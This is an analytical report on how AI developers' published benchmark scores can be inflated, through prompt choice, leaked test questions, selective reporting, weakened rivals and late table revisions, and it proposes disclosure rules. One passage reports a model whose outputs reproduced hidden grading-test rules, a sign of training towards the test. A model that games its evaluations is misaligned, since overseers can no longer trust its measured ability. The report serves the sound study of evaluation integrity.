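An independent test with a single prompt doesn't show whether that prompt is typical. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied this in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it or compare meanings. They used three language models to write roughly 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. They ran six embedding models with every prompt and compared the results with scores on a public leaderboard, which uses one prompt per task.

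For most of the models, leaderboard scores tended to be above the median across prompts, which Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call prompt inflation. But on three tasks, models from the BGE family had leaderboard scores near the bottom of their range, so the scores from their default prompts understated what they could do.

A developer could gain places on the leaderboard by choosing prompts carefully. When one BGE model used its best prompt on every task and the others used their default prompts, it rose from fifth place to third. When the others used their worst prompts, any of the six models could come first. The second case is extreme, but it resembles a launch table in which one lab runs every model.

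A score above the median can have causes other than selection. A developer may have trained the model with the default prompt, and the model should then do better with that prompt than with wording it has never seen.

It is hard to say how far this applies to the leading labs' models, which are far larger than the six embedding models, none of which has more than 0.6 billion parameters. Epoch AI writes that prompts typically matter little when a modern reasoning model takes a simple test like GPQA, but can matter a lot on tests where the model uses tools. Prompt inflation could still explain the one-point gap on GPQA. For a typical embedding model and task, the standard deviation across prompts was 2% to 6% of the score, or roughly 1 to 4 points on a score of 70.

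### Models that have seen the questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked directly for memorised test questions, which an ordinary retest can't reveal. It examined four base models, which are models that developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. If the model then wrote another question from the same test, word for word and with the correct answer, they counted that question as leaked.

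Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions, and in one case copied a typo. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score across 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
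| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But marking leaked questions wrong assumes that the model would have failed all of them without having seen them. On HumanEval, the adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.7%. Yet ERNIE also solved every problem that hadn't leaked, so dropping the leaked ones would have left its score at 100%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 80% of the questions had leaked. The score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% if they count as wrong, but only to about 86% if we drop them:

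17.2 / (100 − 80.1) ≈ 0.86

Dropping questions probably corrects too little, because a model may have memorised some of the remaining ones without being able to recite them exactly. Its true ability probably lies between the two figures, and it isn't clear that ERNIE would still come last. But ERNIE had almost certainly seen many of the tests.

The same study repeated an earlier comparison in which researchers had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, which reduced Kimi's lead from 8.0 points to 5.5. The changes may have made the tasks harder, so we can't attribute the whole of both drops to training towards the test.

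When Kimi was solving 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, its output for nine of them included rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests. Its predecessor's output did so for one.

### Benchmarks that labs report and benchmarks they ignore

If labs train towards the tests they publish, their models should look better on those tests than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for this by estimating each model's general ability from its scores. It assumes that

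score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The researchers estimated models' abilities twice, using benchmarks released since 2024. One estimate used nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading labs had published a result, and the other used ten on which none of them had published one. To put the two estimates on the same scale, the researchers had to include one benchmark in both sets, so they repeated the comparison with different shared benchmarks.

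On average, models appeared 0.12 units more able on the benchmarks that labs report. The paper describes this as a sixth of a year's progress. At its own estimate of 0.55 units a year, it is slightly more:

0.12 / 0.55 ≈ 0.22 years

or between two and three months. That isn't trivial. On the same scale, GPT-5 is only 0.14 units ahead of o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

The researchers tested whether chance could explain the difference by repeatedly splitting the benchmarks into two groups at random. The *p*-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the shared benchmark, so the difference wasn't significant. These results all draw on the same 19 benchmarks, so they aren't independent. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real difference of this size.

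The method may also understate the effect. A benchmark counted as reported if any of the eight labs had ever published a score on it. If only Google had trained towards a benchmark, Anthropic's models would still go into the comparison and dilute the difference. On the other hand, labs may report the benchmarks that measure what customers want, and train their models to be good at those things. This would produce a difference without score management.

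The study also doesn't check the numbers labs publish. Many of the scores come from Epoch AI's own tests or public leaderboards, so a lab could have exaggerated every score in its launch table without affecting the result. The method is better suited to detecting training towards the test. Google DeepMind, one of the eight labs, funded the study, and two of the five authors work there.

Someone could now repeat the test with more data. The original model used 38 benchmarks and 179 AI models. The index that grew out of it covers 264 models, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks for it.

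### Retesting the narrow leads

None of these studies compares models that narrowly led their best rival with models that narrowly trailed, but the SWE-bench figures allow a first attempt. Of the models in the pilot that Vals AI also tested, only GPT-5 narrowly led, and the gap between its reported score and Vals AI's is 5.9 points. Three models narrowly trailed, with an average gap of 3.5 points. We would expect a larger gap for narrow leaders if labs inflated scores to get ahead, but this is almost no evidence of that because there is only one narrow leader.

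The table shows the margin between each model and its rival in the pilot, recalculated using Vals AI's scores for both. GPT-5 is missing because Vals AI doesn't list its rival, Claude Opus 4.1.

| Model | Rival | Reported margin | Vals AI's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.0 | +6.4 |
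| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

Four of the five margins keep their sign. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro's, a narrow deficit that becomes a comfortable lead when both models use the same harness. Gemini also becomes the strongest rival to Claude Opus 4.5, tying it at 76.4%. Google may have tested its model under less favorable conditions than Anthropic did, or the simple harness may suit Gemini unusually well.

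A proper test would need many more models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between the average gaps of the two groups, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × (*s* / *d*)²

models, where *s* is how much gaps typically vary from model to model. The 12 SWE-bench gaps have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would therefore take about 40 narrow leaders and 40 narrow trailers, and detecting a 1-point difference would take about 160 of each.

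The real difference could easily be smaller. In the simulation where labs raised a third of their narrow deficits by a point, about a quarter of the narrow leads had a raised score. The average gap among leaders would then be only about 0.25 points larger, and detecting it would take about 2,600 models in each group. If the gaps varied by only 1 point, as they did on GPQA, about 250 models in each group would be enough. An outside tester who can use the lab's harness and settings therefore needs about a tenth as many models.

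Much of the necessary data already exists. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for their own models. They matched 824 scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, across 13 benchmarks, with the developer's score for the same model and benchmark. They used these pairs to study how to weight benchmarks in an overall ranking, so someone would still have to add launch dates and the best rival's score for each pair. If about a quarter of the margins were narrow, as in the pilot, there would be roughly 100 narrow leaders and 100 narrow trailers. If the gaps varied as much as those on SWE-bench, this would be enough to detect a difference of about 1.3 points between the two groups. The smallest detectable difference would probably be larger in practice, since many of the models may never have been close to a rival and several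 scores come from the same launch.

Lin and Lin also checked how often very small leads remain when models answer the same questions again. They compared pairs of models that had each answered at least 171 of 180 mathematics questions correctly and differed by a single answer. In a second set of responses, the original leader stayed ahead in 24 of 32 comparisons and fell behind in the other eight. Some comparisons shared responses, so the figures are rough. But if a quarter of one-answer leads reverse even with the same harness and questions, a narrow lead that disappears in an independent test isn't good evidence against the lab.

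## Testing for omitted results, chosen rivals and late changes

Researchers can check a lab's published results against independent scores, but a lab can also make its launch table look better by leaving results out, comparing its model with weaker rivals, or revising figures after publication. Researchers can look for all three in public records, although each can also have innocent causes.

### What a missing result tells a reader

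In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that hiding bad news shouldn't work, because people take silence as a bad sign. Economists call this result unravelling. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises it, only the worst news stays hidden if disclosure costs nothing and everyone knows the sender has the information.

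Suppose everyone knows that a lab has run a benchmark, and that its margin over the best rival is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10 points. If the lab publishes nothing, readers might first guess a margin of zero. Any lab with a positive margin would then publish it to avoid being taken for average. Readers would realise this and lower their guess for a silent lab to −5, so a lab at −4 would publish too. The guess keeps falling until only a lab at −10 has nothing to gain from publishing.

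Unravelling stops early if publishing is expensive, or if outsiders don't know whether the result exists. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye analysed the second case in 1985. According to *The Kind of Silence* (2022), Dye also supplied an equation for how far investors mark down a silent firm. In the benchmark example, if a share *q* of labs never ran the test, labs publish only margins above

−10 + 20 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

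If *q* is a quarter, the cutoff is about −3.3. Of 100 launches, 25 have no result, 50 have a margin above −3.3, which the lab publishes, and 25 have a lower margin, which the lab withholds. Readers can't tell labs with no result from labs withholding one. The labs with no result would have averaged zero and the labs withholding one average −6.7, so readers guess a margin of −3.3 for any lab that publishes nothing. A lab with a margin below −3.3 therefore does better by withholding it.

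In this model, labs hide their large deficits and publish their narrow ones, so margins just below zero are not unusually rare. They become rare only if we assume that readers care mainly about which AI model came first, because a lab that trails then gains nothing by publishing, however small the deficit.

The cutoff also falls as readers become surer that the result exists. If there is only a 1% chance that the lab didn't run the test, the cutoff is about −8.2. This may be why labs publish some large deficits on famous benchmarks, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam. Few readers would believe that OpenAI hadn't run that benchmark.

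*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) studies a similar problem in traders' records. If investors don't know when a trader started, the trader can drop the poor early months and appear to have started later. If a lab runs 60 benchmarks and publishes 30, readers likewise can't tell it apart from a lab that ran only 30.

Outsiders sometimes discover results that a lab has left out. A Dutch version of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra has three rows that the English version lacks, including one for Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The Dutch version may be an older draft, since part of it compares Astra with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, while the English version uses Gemini 3.8 Flash. We know that OpenAI had the results, but not why it left them out of the English post.

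### A test for omitted results

If labs leave out unfavourable results, their models should trail more often on the missing benchmarks than on the reported ones. A researcher can check this in four steps.

1. Before looking at any scores, list the benchmarks that readers would expect to see, such as those in the lab's previous launch table and in at least two rivals' recent ones.
2. Mark each benchmark as reported or missing, and note any reason the lab gave for leaving it out.
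3. Find independent scores for the lab's model and its best rival, both from the same tester.
4. Count how often the model trails on the missing benchmarks and on the reported ones.

A weak model will trail on most benchmarks, whether or not the lab reports them, so a test for omitted results needs the reported benchmarks for comparison. The invented example below combines several launches by one lab.

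| Benchmarks | Model trails | Model leads | Share trailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 7 | 21 | 25% |
| Missing | 8 | 4 | 67% |

If omission were unrelated to whether the model trailed, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. But independent scores are scarce, and the researcher might find them for only six of the 12 missing benchmarks. If the model trailed on four of those six, the share would still be 67%, but a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

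One fallback is to predict the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation in its scores, and used this to predict scores they had hidden, with a median error of 4.6 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

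These predictions are far too rough to show that a model is narrowly behind. If the errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 4.6 points means a standard deviation of about 6.8. A model that is half a point behind would then appear ahead about 47% of the time. The average over many missing benchmarks could still be informative, because 100 independent errors of this size would shift it by only about 0.7 points. But a bias shared by all the predictions wouldn't average out. About half of the collected scores come from the models' own developers, so if developers withhold their bad results, the predictions will probably be too high.

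A difference between missing and reported benchmarks doesn't prove selective disclosure. A lab may leave out a benchmark because the strongest models already score close to the maximum. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, which are both close to that point. A lab may also never have tried to do well on the missing benchmarks. For example, it may have trained its model for office work and reported office benchmarks without looking at the rest.

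The best evidence therefore comes from benchmarks that a lab reported for its previous model and then dropped, because the lab had evidently cared about them. The comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't isolate these because it sorted benchmarks by whether any of eight labs had ever reported them.

A rival's recent launch post is another source of expected benchmarks. Chan noticed that OpenAI's 2024 post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's post for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four. The test would check this against independent scores for those four.

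### A test for chosen rivals

Target management can make a model look better even when the lab reports its own score fairly. To detect it, the researcher records three scores for each rival model in a launch table: the score in the table, the score its developer published, and an independent score.

If the table's figure is lower than both the rival's own figure and the independent one, the lab has probably understated the rival's score. If it is lower than the rival's own figure but close to the independent one, the rival's own figure may be too high. The second pattern is probably common, because outside testers usually get lower scores than labs report for themselves. Even an honest lab that retests its rivals' models will therefore tend to publish lower scores than the rivals did.

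The important cases for score management are those where the choice of figure changes which model leads. Suppose a researcher checks 50 rows, using the table's figures for the rivals and then independent ones, and the leader changes in ten. If nine of those ten changes remove a lead the lab had claimed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

Some academic papers have understated rival models' scores. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that said a training method had improved models' reasoning. The replicators traced much of the apparent improvement to the papers' scores for the original models, which were well below those already published. AI labs may do better or worse, but few give readers a uniform comparison. In the 40 reports reviewed in *The novelty exposed*, only eight developers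 had rerun rival models under one setup.

A lab can also report accurate scores but compare its model with an outdated rival. According to Chan, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan didn't think Anthropic's choice was unreasonable, since the older scores were OpenAI's official ones and a footnote mentioned higher results from Microsoft researchers. Chan also found Opus slightly better in use.

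A lab's choice of rival can also make its lead look smaller. The Dutch version of OpenAI's Astra post lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, which gives Astra a lead of 1.5 points over the best rival. The English version lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, which reduces the lead to 0.7 points.

The researcher should also record which rivals and settings the lab left out. Astra's table has no column for xAI or any Chinese lab, and Google's only entry is from its Flash line of faster, cheaper models. The footnotes to OpenAI's post disclose several differences in how it treated the models it included.

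| Benchmark | Difference in treatment | Probably favoured |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra used OpenAI's own harness | OpenAI |
| FrontierCode | Astra received extra instructions about writing clean code | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI removed a six-hour time limit for its own models | OpenAI, slightly |
| ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro | Claude Fable's scores came from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards | Anthropic |
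| BenchCAD | Claude's scores include three changes to the test that Anthropic had described | Anthropic |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 answered when Fable 5.1 was blocked from answering | Anthropic |

OpenAI disclosed all of these differences, and not all of them favour it. Astra still trailed slightly on both FrontierCode measures despite the extra instructions. OpenAI also explained some of the blanks in the table. It left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions, and Astra would have won easily if refusals had counted as failures.

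### A test for late changes

A lab can revise a launch post after publishing it, often without telling readers. The Internet Archive saves dated copies of many web pages, so a researcher can compare every cell of the score table in the first saved copy with the same cell in later ones. For each change, the researcher notes whose score it was, whether the change favored the lab's own model, and whether the lab later reversed it.

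If labs revise scores to reach a threshold, they should mostly revise rows where they narrowly trail, and stop once they lead. Corrections of ordinary mistakes should raise some scores and lower others, and should occur in rows with wide margins as well as narrow ones.

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini, a reporter at *Fortune*, compared several saved copies of the post. The table lists the changes Forlini reported, with some final figures from a later version of the post. The changes to the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, affect how much Astra appears to have improved.

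| Benchmark | Model | Reported figures, in order | First change helped Astra's comparison? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2%, 2%, 4.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2%, 9.4%, 12.2% | No | Yes |
| In-house ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5%, 11.5%, 5.5% | No | Yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83%, 80.5%, 83% | Yes | Yes |
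| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8%, 78%, 83%, 87.8% | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra | 98.6% in a draft for journalists, then 99.9% | Yes | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Astra | 57.7%, 57.9% | Yes | No |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6%, 58.1% | No | No |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5%, 56.4% | No | No |

Five of the nine changes helped Astra's comparison and four hurt it. Four of the nine changes lasted, two that helped and two that hurt. The most striking change, to Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, doubled Astra's lead over that model from 9.8 points to 19.6, but OpenAI later restored the original figure.

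None of the changes appears to have turned a deficit into a lead. Astra was already ahead of every listed rival on Terminal-Bench, and far ahead on ARC-AGI-3. On HealthBench Professional, its closest rival was the older Claude Fable 5, at 60.9%, so raising the other two Claude scores didn't affect Astra's margin over it. The later version still shows Astra trailing by 0.4 and 0.2 points on the two FrontierCode measures, which a lab would have revised first if it were changing scores to pass its rivals.

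OpenAI cited ordinary noise and also told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be "our best estimate of available model performance". It first blamed the post's withdrawal on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and later said that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a lab can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that higher scores are better for marketing.

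OpenAI's explanations for the in-house ExploitBench score are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. But in a footnote to the later version of its post, OpenAI attributes the 5.5% in the table to a 300-turn limit that customers using the highest setting wouldn't face, and says that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. If the footnote is right, the 5.5% understates Sol's performance and makes Astra's 39.0% look about seven times as high as Sol's score, instead of a little over three times.

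This tally can't establish how often OpenAI's revisions favour its own model. A reporter selected the changes and may have favoured large or flattering ones because they make a better story. The nine figures also come from only six benchmarks, and changes on the same benchmark may share a cause. A proper test would include every cell, changed or not, and repeat the comparison for launches that nobody had found suspicious.

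Scores can also differ between translations of the same post. A Japanese version of OpenAI's post lists Claude Fable 5 at 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with 87.8% in the English version. The higher score reduces Astra's lead over its best listed rival from 9.8 points to 7.4. The researcher should save images of the tables as well as the text, because copied text can lose blank cells and put a score next to the wrong model.

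### Random shifts in the target

The tests so far check for suspicious patterns, but they can't show that a target caused a lab to change its score. Finance researchers have a stronger method. They find cases where a firm's target changed for reasons unrelated to the firm, then check whether the firm's earnings changed with it.

*Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore, 2023) used mergers between brokerages, the firms that employ many analysts. When two brokerages merge and both have an analyst covering the same company, one often loses their job. Some analysts are habitually more optimistic than others, so the consensus forecast shifts when one leaves, even though nothing has changed at the company.

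Suppose five analysts' forecasts usually differ from their average by +10, 0, 0, −5 and −5 cents a share. If the most optimistic analyst leaves after a merger, the average forecast falls by 2.5 cents. A company that manages its earnings to match the average forecast should then report about 2.5 cents less, while one that ignores forecasts should report the same earnings as before.

Shore found 27 mergers between 1990 and 2020, after which 232 analysts stopped forecasting. Shore estimated each analyst's usual optimism from an average of about 311 forecasts, then used the optimism of the departing analysts to predict how each company's consensus forecast would shift. Earnings followed the predicted shift roughly one for one. Companies responded through accruals, with only mixed evidence that they changed real spending such as research.

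This is better evidence than a jump at the forecast, because a company can't cause the shift by persuading analysts to lower their forecasts. It depends on the departing analysts being typical, and Shore found no significant difference between them and colleagues who stayed. The affected companies were larger than average, so small ones may behave differently.

Earnings also fell after forecast cuts, by about as much as they rose after forecast increases. Shore argues that a special reward for just reaching the forecast wouldn't produce this symmetry, and attributes it instead to managers' wish to support the share price. Firms might therefore manage earnings in response to forecasts without leaving a jump at the forecast, and labs might respond to rivals' scores in the same way.

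### When a rival launches first

The closest counterpart for AI labs is a rival's launch a few days before their own. The threshold suddenly rises, and the lab has no time to train a better model. It can still rerun a benchmark, change the harness or effort setting, drop a row, or compare itself with a different rival. If labs do this in response to rivals, such changes should be more common on benchmarks where the rival has just raised the best score than on others in the same launch table. The size of the response is

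average change on the raised benchmarks − average change on the others

For example, if the lab's scores rose by 0.8 points on the first group and 0.2 on the second, the response would be 0.6 points. The subtraction removes the effect of late changes that apply to the whole table, such as a better final version of the model.

Astra's launch shows how this would work. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September, one day before Astra. Excluding safety tests, OpenAI's table has 16 rows with scores for Fable 5.1 and at least one other rival. Fable 5.1 beat the other listed rivals on eight of them, raising the threshold for Astra. Forlini describes changes to one of those eight, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and to two of the other eight, FrontierMath and HealthBench Professional. So there is no sign that OpenAI concentrated on the benchmarks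 where Anthropic had just raised the threshold.

OpenAI also had little reason to leave Fable 5.1 out of the table, because doing so wouldn't have changed whether Astra led on any of the 16 rows. A launch would be more informative if a rival had just turned several of the lab's narrow leads into narrow deficits.

The main difficulty is finding out what the lab would have published before the rival's launch. Drafts sent to journalists, scores from early testers and the settings the lab used for its previous model can help. But labs often don't publish their settings. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the results it examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, so a researcher could easily miss a change of prompt or effort setting.

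Rivals' launches are also less random than brokerage mergers. A company may rush out a model because it hears that a competitor is about to launch, and the competitor may have prepared for that. Launches at annual conferences would be the best cases, because companies usually set those dates months ahead. As a check, the researcher could repeat the test with rivals that launched a few days after the lab did, since the lab couldn't have seen their scores.

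The interval has to be short, because over several months labs can respond by building better models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) finds that developers improve more in categories where they lag behind competitors. This could be ordinary competition, with developers working hardest on their weaknesses. It could also be partly luck, since a developer whose rating in one category is low by chance will appear to lag there and then catch up.

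## Disclosure rules that would leave less room

Many of the tests above are weak because they need information that labs don't have to publish, such as how often they ran a benchmark and which results they left out. Disclosure rules could make that information public and leave less room for score management. Researchers have measured the effects of some of the similar rules in medicine, accounting and investment management. Reporting usually improved, but some people found ways around the rules.

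### Naming the benchmarks first

A lab that picks its benchmarks after seeing the scores can make an ordinary model look like a clear leader. Suppose a model leads its best rival on ten of 20 benchmarks and trails on the other ten. The lab can publish only the ten where its model leads. If it had to name ten benchmarks before testing, without knowing how the model would do, the model would lead on about five of them.

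Medical researchers face the same temptation, because a drug trial measures many outcomes and one may improve by chance. Trial registration requires them to name the main outcome in a public database in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had registered, and two (8%) found such a benefit.

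Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on another measure of heart health. If their researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) would have reported success, almost the same as the earlier rate.

Registration began for all of these trials at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials used tougher comparisons, but the share that compared the drug with a placebo was similar, at 60% of the early trials and 64% of the later ones. Still, patients on a placebo in the later trials probably got better ordinary care, which would leave less for a new drug to improve.

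Researchers can also register one outcome and report another. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* sampled trials published between 2011 and 2015 and found that in a third of them the main outcome didn't match the registered one. Those trials tended to report larger effects. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals that had endorsed reporting standards. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the papers on those 67 trials omitted 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing the change, an average of more than five of each per trial.

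Psychologists have tried a stricter version called a Registered Report. Before the researchers collect any data, a journal reviews their plan for the study and promises to publish the results, whatever they are. More than 300 journals have adopted the format since 2013, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers and in 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

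Publishing a plan without that promise may achieve much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 studies that had published a plan with 193 similar studies that hadn't, excluding Registered Reports. The studies with plans did not have a lower share of positive results. Some of the gap between 96% and 44% may therefore come from the promise to publish, and some from researchers using Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

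A lab could limit selective disclosure by making a similar promise to publish every result on a list of named benchmarks. But labs run benchmarks throughout development, so a lab could wait until it knew its likely results and then name the benchmarks it expected to win. A rule that fixed most of the list would be safer. It could include every benchmark from the lab's previous launch table, plus any that at least two rivals had recently used. A lab could still drop a benchmark, but it would have to publish one last score and explain why.

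The leading labs generally publish their benchmark lists with the results. A rule like this would add little work for them, because they have usually run most of these tests already. They would mainly need to do an extra round of testing on benchmarks they consider faulty or too easy.

### Reconciling a special score to a standard one

US companies must calculate their official earnings under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), a common set of rules. Many also announce an adjusted figure that leaves out costs they consider unusual. A firm might report official earnings of $1.70 a share and adjusted earnings of $1.90, after leaving out 20 cents for closing a factory. The adjusted figure helps investors if the firm rarely closes factories, but overstates its usual profits if it closes one every year.

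Since March 2003, the SEC's Regulation G has required a company that publishes an adjusted figure to show the closest official figure as well, and to itemise the difference. In *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) used 104,954 quarterly results from 1998 to 2004 to test how well the costs that firms left out predicted further costs over the following year. A truly unusual cost shouldn't predict any. Each dollar left out was associated with 55 cents of later expenses before the SEC began to intervene, and 24 cents afterwards.

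Kolev and colleagues also looked at 28 firms that stopped publishing adjusted figures after the SEC intervened. These firms had previously left out more recurring costs than other firms had, which suggests the rule discouraged some of the worst offenders.

The effect on thresholds was smaller. *The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures* (Heflin and Hsu, 2008) found a modest fall in the probability that published earnings met or beat forecasts. *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?* (Black, Christensen and colleagues) found some evidence that firms became less likely to use adjusted figures to meet a target they would otherwise have missed. None of these findings can be attributed to Regulation G alone, because it took effect soon after the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

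AI labs could follow the same principle by publishing a score from a standard harness beside any score from a special one. OpenAI would report 63% beside 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and attribute the difference to the harness. xAI would report Grok 3's single-attempt score on the AIME beside the one based on 64 attempts. This would remove most of the benefit of choosing a favourable harness or effort setting, because readers could compare the standard scores.

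*Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of answers from SEC staff, covers several ways around Regulation G that labs could also use.

| SEC staff's position on earnings | Possible counterpart for benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| The official figure needs equal or greater prominence, including in headlines | A launch post can't put the special score in the table and the standard one in a footnote |
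| A firm that changes its adjustments may have to restate earlier figures | A lab that changes its harness retests its previous model |
| Leaving out one-off costs but keeping one-off gains can be misleading | A lab that removes faulty tasks its model failed also removes faulty tasks it passed |
| Some figures mislead even with detailed disclosure | Footnotes don't excuse a comparison between 64 attempts and one |

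Labs already publish some of this information, as xAI did for Grok 3. But a reader often has to look for the standard score elsewhere, and many benchmarks have no agreed standard.

The benchmark's creators are best placed to define a standard harness. Any harness will suit some models better than others, as Vals AI's simple harness seemed to suit Gemini 3 Pro, which is a fair objection to relying on the standard score alone. But a lab could still publish the score from its own harness beside the standard one. Reporting both would require one more set of runs.

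Readers may also lose information. Heflin and Hsu found that firms became less willing to use adjusted earnings to describe their lasting performance. Gomez, Heflin and Wang (2023) found that after the SEC told firms to stop publishing complete adjusted income statements, the firms' earnings announcements became less informative and analysts' forecasts became less accurate. But the SEC had banned a format in these cases, whereas a reconciliation rule only adds a second figure.

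### Reporting every variant and every run

An investment manager may run the same strategy in several clients' portfolios and want to advertise only the best one. Suppose one portfolio holds $90 million and returned 4%, while another holds $10 million and returned 20%. The Global Investment Performance Standards, or GIPS (2021), require a firm that follows them to group similar portfolios into a composite and report the average, weighted by the money in each:

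0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%

The GIPS *Q & A Database* explains that every portfolio whose owner pays fees and lets the firm make the investment decisions must belong to at least one composite. Otherwise firms could leave out portfolios that did badly.

Little evidence exists on how much the composite rule changes reported returns. Foster, Pyles and Ngo (2021), in *GIPS and Hedge Funds*, found that hedge-fund firms claiming to follow the standards charged lower performance fees than others, but their past performance was not significantly different. Firms choose whether to follow the standards, so this comparison can't show the rule's effect.

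A lab could calculate a similar average across effort settings. If 80% of customers' use is at a default setting that scores 84%, and 20% is at a maximum setting that scores 90%, the weighted score is 85.2%. Labs may not want to reveal how customers use their models, but they could at least report the score at the default setting.

Unreleased versions have no customers, so for them the useful part of the rule is the complete list. A lab that privately tests 27 versions on Arena, for example, would publish all 27 scores, and readers could then estimate how much of the top score was due to luck. But labs test many versions during training, and listing them all would be pointless. The rule would have to cover only the versions that the lab seriously considered releasing, which leaves some room for argument about which ones count.

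A simpler rule would require labs to state how many runs they made as well as how many they averaged. For the imaginary model whose GPQA Diamond score varies by 1.6 points between runs, averaging the best four of 20 runs would raise the reported score by about 2.1 points on average. The lab could still truthfully describe the result as an average of four runs.

Some launch posts already include the number of runs the lab averaged, as Anthropic's post for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Software can count runs automatically, so reporting the number takes almost no effort, but outsiders can't easily check it without seeing the lab's records.

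### Saying how uncertain a lead is

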